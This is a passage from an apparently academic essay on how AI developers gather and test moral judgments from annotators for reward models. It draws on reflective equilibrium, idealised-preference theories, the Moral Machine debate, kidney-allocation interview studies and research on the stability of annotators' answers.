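Philosophers offer a harder test, because they have spent years reflecting on such cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared them with other academics. Participants judged trolley problems, in which saving several people means that one person dies, and the order of the problems varied. They also chose between responses to a deadly disease, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or deaths. The researchers made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case or other ways of describing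 it.

The order and wording affected philosophers as much as other academics, and the pause didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they had expertise on these questions were no less affected. In 2012, the same researchers had found that the order of cases could even influence which general principles philosophers later endorsed. This is a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because a person may adjust her principles to fit a judgment she would not have made if the cases had come in another order.

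According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the wide version reply that people should reflect on psychology too, so they can learn about order effects and compensate. The 2015 results suggest that individuals may struggle to do this on their own. A builder can more easily vary the order across annotators and compare the answers. Together, the experiments give little reason to expect much from a pause alone, and somewhat more reason to try presenting new facts and arguments, as later interview methods do.

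### Aiming at what people would want

If actual reflection is imperfect, a builder might aim at the answers people would give under ideal conditions. Philosophers developed this idea in theories of what is good for a person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want for her as she actually is. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself. For example, the informed version would not need a map, but she would want the actual person to have one.

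In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied similar thinking to a future superintelligent AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing Fred box A follows his request but doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky extends this from one fact to a person's whole outlook, and from Fred to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't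 count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

The proposal includes three measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now.
- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.

Yudkowsky's scheme considers how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to stop or call a programmer if human wishes proved too chaotic to predict. He described the scheme as an initial procedure that people's predicted wishes could replace, and said he might abandon it within a year. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment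 target)*, a later account, recommends it only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated targets.

Nobody can compute these predictions, and a reward model for today's chatbots has a more modest purpose. Yudkowsky's advice for ordinary life is more useful here. He says that a helpful person should act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes only if the friend would readily agree with it. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. A company could follow this rule by giving annotators the missing facts and recording what they then say, without predicting what they would think after years of moral growth.

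In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, set out six possible targets, only one of which is informed preferences. The six lead to different conclusions about the man with the ill mother.

| Gabriel's target | What the chatbot would try to follow |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal wording of the man's question |
| Expressed intentions | What he meant by it, perhaps including help with what to say tonight |
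| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour on earlier evenings suggests he prefers |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and understood his mother's condition |
| Interest or well-being | What would be best for him, whether or not he wants it |
| Values | What the chatbot morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it |

Gabriel favours values as the target, partly because a system could satisfy one person's preferences or interests at someone else's expense. The man might prefer whatever gives him a quiet evening, while the mother has interests of her own. Since people disagree about values, Gabriel looks for fair principles that they could still endorse on reflection. The annotator's click doesn't neatly match any of the six targets. She is a stranger to the man, so her answer can't reveal his intentions or preferences, and is at most a small piece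 of evidence about what her society values.

### Objections to idealised answers

Someone has to decide what counts as ideal reflection. Brandt imagines people vividly aware of the facts, Rawls imagines a calm judge, and Yudkowsky imagines people who have grown up further together. These standards could lead to different verdicts. Yudkowsky hoped to limit the designers' influence by letting people's predicted wishes rewrite the procedure. But he concedes that programmers choose where the process starts, and that different acceptable starting points might lead to different final procedures. A company that claims to follow people's reflected values would therefore still have chosen the starting point itself, and that choice might determine the result.

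Even after careful reflection, two people can reach opposite conclusions because they started from different judgments or revised different ones along the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon would go back to the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If both decisions still look sound, he accepts that both views may be equally justified. This is a respectable position in philosophy, but it doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer a user who asks about the disputed question.

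David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether an ideal judge is possible. To compare two lives fully, a person would need to experience each one firsthand. But some lives are the way they are because the person living them has known nothing else, so anyone who has also experienced the alternatives can no longer see such a life in the same way.

Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that becoming fully informed could change someone's character and concerns so much that she became, in effect, a different sort of person. It isn't obvious, then, why the original person should accept the changed person's verdict.

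These two objections are much weaker against small idealisations. An annotator who learns that the mother forgets within the hour is still the same person, and can say whether the fact changed her judgment. They grow stronger with what Yudkowsky calls distance, because at some point the actual person can no longer understand or endorse the answer a designer attributes to her.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a difficulty that applies even when we idealize people's judgments only slightly. We prefer a witness who saw an accident in daylight because light helps people see what happened. Calm and knowledge could improve moral judgments in the same way if there are moral facts. But some theories say that something is good because an ideal person would favor it. These theories leave no independent fact for her to detect, so their defenders need another reason to prefer her attitudes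 to anyone else's.

A developer who believes that some moral answers are correct can fairly easily justify collecting judgments under good conditions for reflection. A developer who wants only to serve people's attitudes has to explain why their current attitudes aren't enough. The most promising explanation is that people want their considered views to prevail, which a survey could partly test.

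About 1,000 US-based workers on Mechanical Turk answered a survey on eight disputed moral questions, including early abortion. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% of respondents thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who didn't consider early abortion immoral said that credible scientific evidence that the fetus is conscious wouldn't change their view.

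The respondents then rated seven ways of deciding social policy, including democracy, thinking for a long time, and a debate between well-intentioned experts. They rated each method for an unspecified setting and for a future society of highly intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. The researchers also asked them to suppose that the method reached the opposite of their own view, first in general and then on abortion. Support fell at each step, but even on abortion the average response favoured every method except choosing a policy that friends and family agreed with.

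This is some evidence that people can accept a procedure while disliking its result, but it is weak because people tend to agree with survey statements. Most respondents also expected the methods to move towards their own opinions, though this explained only part of their support. The questions concerned social policy rather than AI, and the sample wasn't nationally representative. Most importantly, respondents were endorsing the deliberations of an imaginary society of wise and benevolent people, so their trust can't be assumed to extend to a company's two-hour workshop.

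### The argument against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton dispute an assumption behind much of this debate, that an AI system should follow preferences. They argue that a preference leaves out much of the meaning of the value behind it. One person may prefer reply A out of respect for the mother and another out of dislike for awkward pretence, but both click the same reply.

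They also argue that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that they are, because it gives each reply a single score. Suppose an annotator is torn between honesty in reply A and kindness in reply B, and chooses each half the time. The formula gives the two replies equal scores. Now suppose someone improves the wording of A, and she prefers the new version to the old one 73% of the time. The new version's score must be 1 higher than the old version's, and therefore 1 higher than B's. The formula then predicts that she will also choose the new version over B 73% of the time. But slightly better wording may not settle a conflict between honesty and kindness, and she might still choose each reply half the time.

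Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A chatbot that advises families might have to be truthful with the son, explain both approaches and consider the mother's interests. The reward model then wouldn't have to determine which of two decent replies is better for everyone. The choice between first and reflected answers would remain, because people also have hasty opinions about what an adviser should do, but they would reflect on the standards for a role instead of a single reply.

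### Does language-model training already resemble reflective equilibrium?

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that AI companies have arrived at something like Daniels's method without intending to. They start with messy human judgments, filter them, propose general principles, test the resulting model and make changes. Brophy focuses on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. He thinks wide reflective equilibrium describes this work better than the idea that designers program in fixed moral axioms, and that companies could use it to justify their choices.

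In reflective equilibrium, a firm judgment about a case can force a change in the principle itself. Something similar can happen at the level of a whole company, where staff may notice that a principle produces bad answers, rewrite it and train a new model. The resemblance is much weaker within a single training run, because the principles are fixed. Brophy accepts this, but suggests that a model can interpret the principles flexibly, much as the US Supreme Court interprets the Constitution without amending it.

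Ordinary RLHF is even further from reflective equilibrium. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the annotators' choices, which stay fixed. An annotator never learns that her choice of A conflicts with her answer about lying to save a life, so she has no opportunity to revise either. Reflective equilibrium also involves one person examining their beliefs together, but an RLHF dataset contains fragments of many people's beliefs. A model that fits the dataset well may therefore match no one's considered view.

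Brophy is more convincing when he recommends the method as a guide to improvement. He wants companies to make their principles revisable and the process of revision more legitimate. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) had already outlined a system along these lines. A dataset of acceptable decisions could represent the moral judgments, and rules or measurable indicators could represent the principles. Either the software or the user can flag a conflict and start a joint discussion, but the user has to agree to any change.

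Jonker and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to negotiate fairly. Fairness might mean equal shares, shares in proportion to what each side invested, or larger shares for those in greater need. Software can calculate how a proposed deal scores on each measure. But they point out that wide reflective equilibrium doesn't provide anything close to an algorithm for moral decisions, so the person still has to decide which kind of fairness the negotiation calls for.

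## Choosing whom to ask and how to put the question

The right people to ask depend on why the company would listen to them. Coyne distinguishes three roles they could play: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. Each role calls for different recruits and a different question.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother stopped speaking to her two years ago and has since moved. She asks how to find his new address, and the chatbot explains how to search public property records. She may only want to send him a letter, but he may have moved to get away from her. The company that makes the chatbot wants to know whether to train it not to give replies like this.

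Coyne divides the evidence role in two because annotators may know facts about the world or about what a community thinks. The company could therefore ask four different questions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to word the question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who match the designers' answers on test cases | "Does this reply comply with the company's privacy policy?" | Someone has misread the policy, or the policy is unclear |
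| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge, such as those who support victims of stalking | "Given what you know about stalking, is this reply likely to help someone do harm?" | Some annotators are mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people in your community find this reply unacceptable?" | The community may be divided, and the company should record the split |
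| Authority | A random sample that represents the public | "As a representative of the public, do you think the chatbot should be allowed to give this reply?" | People have a real dispute, and the company needs a fair way to settle it |

One person can honestly give different answers to these questions. She might say the reply complies with the policy, because the records are public, but could well help a stalker. She might still want the chatbot to give it, because most people who look for a relative mean no harm. If the company stores all these answers under the label "harmlessness", its reward model will learn a mixture of them.

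Asking people what their community would think can also hide how divided the community is. If 60 people in 100 object to the reply and everyone knows this, all 100 should answer that most people would object. A company with a representative sample would do better to ask each person for her own view and count the answers.

If the annotators are judging a fact instead, a majority can be strong evidence. With 101 annotators who each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they are all missing the same piece of information and each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

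Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has none. A group might acquire some if the company draws its members at random from the public and agrees in advance to let them decide. He compares such a group to a small legislature. A company that removes members for disagreeing with its staff takes away the independence that gave the group its authority. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in a jury, whose verdict carries weight because it is likely to be right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

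### The roles that well-known projects assumed

In a survey of earlier projects, Coyne treats OpenAI's 2022 work as a clear case of extension. In that work, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests the researchers wanted some knowledge they lacked.

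Anthropic's project mostly treated its workers as a source of evidence. Bai and colleagues chose people who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, and didn't screen these workers for agreement. They hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. Coyne argues that they made this evidence less independent by discussing hard cases with workers on Slack, though he accepts that they may have needed to.

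Glaese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind asked annotators whether replies broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Coyne classifies this as evidence because an annotator can detect financial advice fairly objectively. It could also count as extension, since the designers wrote the rules.

He sees jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, as an example of the authority role. Their system models each annotator separately, and a developer chooses which groups should decide a case and in what proportions. This makes the choice of decision-makers visible but still leaves it to the developer.

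Many projects don't tell annotators whose standards to apply. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could take that as a request to apply company policy, community standards or her own opinion. Coyne suggests that such vagueness partly explains why annotators often disagree. He also calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators, so this is still a hypothesis.

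Confusion about roles can also obscure who is responsible for a chatbot's behaviour. A company might claim that the public chose its chatbot's values even though its staff had removed the annotators they disagreed with.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers can settle the chatbot's tone, a community can say what it finds offensive, and people with medical knowledge can check a dose. He would give authority over politically controversial questions to representatives of the public. For moral questions, the choice depends partly on whether a correct answer exists for annotators to find. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne rules out the evidence role, which leaves the extension and authority roles.

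The brother's address raises both a factual question and a moral one. The factual question is how often stalkers use property records, and the moral question is how to weigh his privacy against his sister's wish to contact him. A builder could ask different people about each part, but this would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts.

### Recruiting across countries

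A representative pool of annotators has roughly the same make-up as the population, while a diverse pool includes a wide range of people, whatever their share of the population. Coyne thinks diversity matters more when annotators are looking for harms, because people in a group often notice dangers that outsiders miss. A company that wants to measure public opinion needs a representative pool.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues pursued both aims in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States matched census figures. The researchers also linked each person's ratings to a detailed profile, so developers can check whose preferences a model has learned.

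PRISM includes people from many countries but is representative of only two. It averages 20 people per country, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Twenty people are enough to turn up objections that an American pool might miss, but far too few to estimate what a country thinks.

### What each answer format records

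The format of the answer also determines what a company can learn from the people it recruits.

| Format | Example | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | "Is this reply acceptable?" | Whether the reply crosses a line | How far it crosses, and whether the case was close |
| Rating scale | "How harmful is it, from 0 to 100?" | A degree of harm | A common standard, because people use the numbers differently |
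| Pairwise choice | "Which of these two replies is less harmful?" | The order of the two replies | Whether either reply is acceptable |
| Forced trade-off between people | "Whose interests should come first, the brother's or the sister's?" | Who wins if one of them must lose | Compromises, and the view that neither should come first |
| Verdict with written reasons | "Is it acceptable, and why?" | The considerations the person mentions | Speed, and an easy way to turn the answer into a number |

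Rating scales can misrank replies when different people rate different replies. A strict annotator might give the better of two replies 50 out of 100, while a lenient annotator gives the worse one 65. The worse reply then scores higher, even if both annotators would have preferred the other. A pairwise choice avoids this because each annotator applies her own standard to both replies. Adding a yes/no verdict on each reply would show whether the preferred one is good enough to use.

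Written reasons help a builder notice when an annotator misread the case or objected to something else. But she may have thought of those reasons after reaching her verdict, as Haidt's interviews suggested, so a builder shouldn't assume that they explain it.

### Comparing replies or scoring them

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise choices with detailed scoring, using 51 lawyers as judges. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. For some tasks, a lawyer scored each answer with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that earn or lose points. For others, the lawyer chose the better answer in each pair.

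The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to score one with a rubric. Their comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more closely. They chose the answer intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers pooled the judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

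Much of the lawyers' success may have come from noticing length, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers rewrote weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and collected judgments on 300 matched pairs. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the above-chance preference for better answers. If that share held across the whole study, comparisons would favour the better answer only about 56% of the time without the help of length, close to the rubrics' 54%. However, a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions, and length may have raised the rubric scores too.

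Comparisons probably save time on moral questions too, since choosing between two replies takes less work than scoring each against a list. The accuracy result is harder to transfer. Yang and colleagues could check the lawyers' judgments against an intended order because they had instructed the model to write answers of different quality. To do the same with moral advice, a researcher would first have to decide which advice was right. Quick comparisons could also be more harmful here if annotators rely on length, because the reward model would learn that longer moral advice is better.

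Rubrics also show which criterion an answer failed, so an auditor can question that criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by letting annotators consult a rubric before they compare answers.

### Forty million forced choices

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it with colleagues elsewhere in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

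In every dilemma, one group died if the car stayed on course and the other died if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session included 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The software also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course.

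Because these details varied at the same time, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one, averaged over the others. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so visitors saved the younger group roughly three times out of four. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers were weaker.

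Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster of mostly Latin American countries. About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. Men and women differed slightly in the strength of their preferences, as did more and less religious people, but none of the six characteristics in the survey reversed a preference.

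In Coyne's terms, these answers are evidence about public opinion. The researchers didn't treat them as authoritative, and wrote that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy. The visitors also chose to take part, so the results may best describe internet users interested in technology.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website who thought a self-driving car should ignore people's gender had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, while the other could also choose to treat both lives equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who had the third option chose equal treatment.

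Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on the first group's choices would score saving women almost 2 points higher than saving men, which is a large gap. Those choices would not show that nearly everyone in the other group rejected the distinction. Adding more people or more comparisons wouldn't correct the error, because the first group was never given the option to reject it.

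In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues conceded that visitors couldn't state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that visitors could still ignore age by deciding on other grounds, and that the preference for the young would have disappeared if millions had done so. They also objected to Bigman and Gray's wording, in which the first two options mentioned killing while the third referred only to treating lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately.

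Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, but 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, so the wording clearly had some effect.

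They also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors still favoured the young, but wanted the car to treat people of high and low status equally, even though their earlier choices had favoured high status. The sliders were an imperfect test because each started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on her earlier choices, so a visitor who wanted equality had to notice the estimate and move the slider.

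The result on status is especially persuasive because visitors rejected a preference that the sliders had suggested to them. The result on age is less clear, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, while the slider users favoured children. A company that wanted to follow public opinion on age would need to test several wordings before training on the answers.

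Builders of reward models can make the same mistake when they ask annotators to compare two chatbot replies. An annotator who sees two ways of helping the woman find her brother may think the chatbot should offer neither, and may also want it to ask why he broke off contact. Adding the options "neither is acceptable", "both are acceptable" and "it depends on something I don't know" would let the annotator say so.

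### How people decide who gets a kidney

Even with suitable options, an annotator's choices may not show how she made them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney transplants. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their decisions.

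People who agreed that a fact mattered often used it differently. Some gave a patient more weight for each additional dependent child, while others cared only whether the patient had any. One participant explained that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether it happened to one child or two. Others counted only young children. Some participants considered time on the waiting list important only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

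Participants also combined the facts in different ways. Some gave each patient points and chose the one with the higher total. Others ignored small differences and based their choice on the most important remaining difference. When the researchers showed them five descriptions of decision strategies, many said they weighed the facts against each other, but they couldn't give exact weights. Their explanations of particular choices were more informative than these general descriptions.

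Many models of moral judgment are linear, which means they multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add the results. Suppose a participant cares whether a patient has children but not how many. From her choices between patients with one child and patients with none, a linear model learns that she values a child as much as five extra years of life. She then has to choose between two patients. The first has three children, and the second has one child but would gain nine more years of life. The model counts the two additional children as worth ten years, so it predicts that she will choose the first patient. She chooses the second, because both patients have children and the second would gain more years.

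A model with if-then rules could handle this case, but Keswani and colleagues think it would need different rules for each person and perhaps an unmanageable number of them. Neural networks can learn such patterns without explicit rules, which helps a reward model predict people's choices but makes it harder to check whether the model reached its prediction for reasons the person would accept.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which facts mattered. One had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, then realised during a comparison that they might indicate quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information about the patients. These numbers aren't a reliable estimate of how common such changes are among annotators. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the two comparisons because people in an earlier study had often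 changed their answers to them. Asking for reasons may also have prompted some of the changes, so written reasons may affect a judgment as well as record it.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Moral comparisons take time, so some researchers use active learning, in which a program updates its model of the person after each answer and then picks the comparison it estimates will be most informative. One method chooses the pair of options for which the model is least certain of the person's choice. A Bayesian method keeps track of many possible models and picks a pair for which they predict different answers.

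Suppose researchers use a program to estimate how many extra years of life an annotator considers equivalent to a patient having a child, and they assume that the answer is between 0 and 16. The program first has her choose between a patient with a child and a childless patient who would gain eight more years. If she chooses the parent, this implies that the answer is above eight, so the program next tries twelve. Each choice halves the range, so four questions narrow it to one year.

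Now suppose she chose the parent quickly, and later decides that having a child should count for only about three years. The program has already ruled out everything below eight years, so its later questions cover the wrong range. A program that allows for errors can recover, but needs more questions. Random questions are less efficient when her view is stable, but they don't depend on her first answer.

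*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with computer simulations. The researchers created artificial decision-makers with known weights, some of whom changed those weights partway through a series of up to 50 comparisons. They then measured how well each method predicted the decision-makers' choices on 1,000 new comparisons.

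Before the weights changed, active learning was more accurate than random questions. With five facts about each patient, the Bayesian method regained its lead within about 20 comparisons on average, even when the weights changed completely. With ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, active learning was often no better than random questions and sometimes worse.

Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the program relied on a wrong model of how the decision-maker chose. In some simulations, the program estimated fixed weights while the decision-maker used if-then rules, gave a fact more weight when another was present, or relied on facts that the program couldn't see. Small mismatches did little harm, but with large ones active learning performed about as well as random questions, because the program was choosing questions to measure weights that the decision-maker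 didn't use.

The effect of inconsistent answers depended on their cause. If the decision-maker had steady weights but sometimes slipped when two options were close, the Bayesian method still did better than asking random questions. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, most of that advantage disappeared.

These results show when active learning can fail, but because the decision-makers were artificial, they don't show how often it would fail with real annotators. Half of the participants in the kidney interviews used thresholds or similar rules, so a builder has reason to check whether annotators do the same. As a precaution, the builder can start with practice questions and leave those answers out of the training data. The builder can also set aside some randomly chosen comparisons as a test. If the model predicts those answers poorly, the program may have relied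 too heavily on an early answer or wrongly assumed how the annotator decides.

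## Testing whether the answers are stable enough to train on

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to search property records so she can find her estranged brother. An annotator decides that the chatbot shouldn't explain, but when he sees the same question three days later, he decides that explaining is acceptable. A company that asks him only once will record one of these answers and never learn about the other. Before training on such answers, a company can check how often they change and why.

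### Answers from people with no settled view

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier answers predicted their later ones poorly. Many of the answers were apparently non-attitudes, given by people who had no real opinion but may have wanted to cooperate or avoid seeming ignorant. Offering "don't know" as an option in a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

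Other people have relevant values but form a view only when someone asks. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes this. A constructed preference depends on whatever the question brings to mind. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", and they may choose one option but rate another higher. The annotator may have thought about stalking on the first day and about reconciliation on the second.

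Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a constructed preference can still be worth training on. If a rater would choose reply A three times out of four because its advantages usually seem more important to her, she has a weak preference, which the Bradley–Terry formula represents as a gap of 1.1 between the replies' scores. The formula gives the same gap if she chooses A that often because it is usually on the left of the screen, but then the gap doesn't reflect her values. If she has no view at all, she would choose A about half the time over many repeats, but the company sees only one of those choices.

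### Four checks and what they miss

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to test whether an annotator's answers are consistent. For the question about the brother, a company could apply them like this:

1. Repeat the question in a later session, with at least 20 other items in between and the earlier answer hidden. An annotator who answers at random will agree with herself only about half the time, which suggests a non-attitude.
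2. Reword the question without changing its meaning, for instance from "how harmful is this reply?" to "how dangerous is this reply?" A large change in her answer suggests a constructed preference.
3. If she is comparing two replies, swap their positions. An annotator who keeps choosing the reply on the left is probably taking a shortcut.
4. Compare her answers to related questions. If she objects to helping a woman find her brother, she would normally object to helping a man find his sister. If her answers to such questions follow no pattern, she may have no general view about privacy between relatives.

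An inconsistency isn't always a mistake. The annotator may object to helping the man but not the woman because she thinks men are more likely to hurt an estranged relative. She may also answer consistently without having a view, because she remembers what she answered before.

Like the repeat test, the other three checks can miss annotators who interpret a criterion differently from each other but apply their own interpretation consistently. For example, one annotator might accept the reply because they take "harmful" to mean illegal, while another rejects it because they take "harmful" to mean likely to get someone hurt. The company would see a conflict of values, although the two might agree if they discussed the case.

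To find such misunderstandings, a company can interview annotators about what they think the criterion means. It can also use differential item functioning analysis to look for questions that two groups answer differently even though they answer related questions alike.

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those 500 repeats are enough to estimate the whole pool's consistency to within about 4 percentage points, but each annotator's own score is only a rough estimate. An annotator who gives the same answer on 76% of repeats in the long run could easily score from 57% to 95% on a set of 20, so one low score is weak grounds for dismissing her.

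### Kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, three designed to be easy and three to be contested. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts to make these pairs harder to recognise.

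The first study recruited 30 people and the second recruited 82, but the results cover only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers requested. If the people who dropped out were less careful, the results overstate how stable a typical annotator's answers are.

For each pair, the researchers measured how often a participant made the choice that she made more often overall.

| Pair in the second study | How often people made their own usual choice | Share of all answers for the more popular patient |
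|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.0–99.6% | 99.2–99.7% |
| Contested pair 1 | 85.8% | 63.2% |
| Contested pair 2 | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Contested pair 3 | 87.9% | 71.9% |

Suppose someone makes her usual choice 86% of the time, independently in each session. Over two sessions, she makes it both times with probability 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and makes the other choice both times with probability 0.14 × 0.14, or 0.02. Her two answers therefore match about 76% of the time, which may look alarming in a repeat test even though she has a fairly clear preference.

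These figures also limit how accurate a model can be. The best prediction of her next answer is her usual choice, so no predictor can be right more than 86% of the time. A model that isn't told who is answering has a lower limit. In the second contested pair, it can't exceed 52.9%, the share of answers that favored the more popular patient. A builder whose reward model scores badly on contested questions should work out this limit before concluding that the model is at fault.

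Participants were almost evenly divided on that pair, but most of them chose the same patient most of the time. Someone who tossed a coin each time would make their more frequent choice about 59% of the time over 20 presentations, well below the 86.4% that Boerstler and colleagues found. The split therefore came mostly from real differences between people.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the second contested pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact about the patients. Participants changed their answers more often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

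Some of these participants may have been indifferent. A person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose a different one each day without changing her values. But close comparisons are also the most informative about how someone weighs the facts, so an active-learning program that selects for them will tend to collect the least stable answers.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. In the second study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, whereas each single-session model had at most 60 answers. Models of different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time even when the answers came from a fixed rule, so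 much of the apparent change in people's answers came from having so little data per session.

The participants were mostly Americans with nothing at stake, and they answered only one kind of moral question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a smaller test that is closer to chatbot training. People compared two replies to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply drew on stored information about them. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if each person had a fixed 80% chance of making their usual choice. Unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain the changes, because these were people's own questions.

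### Inconsistent ratings in two public datasets

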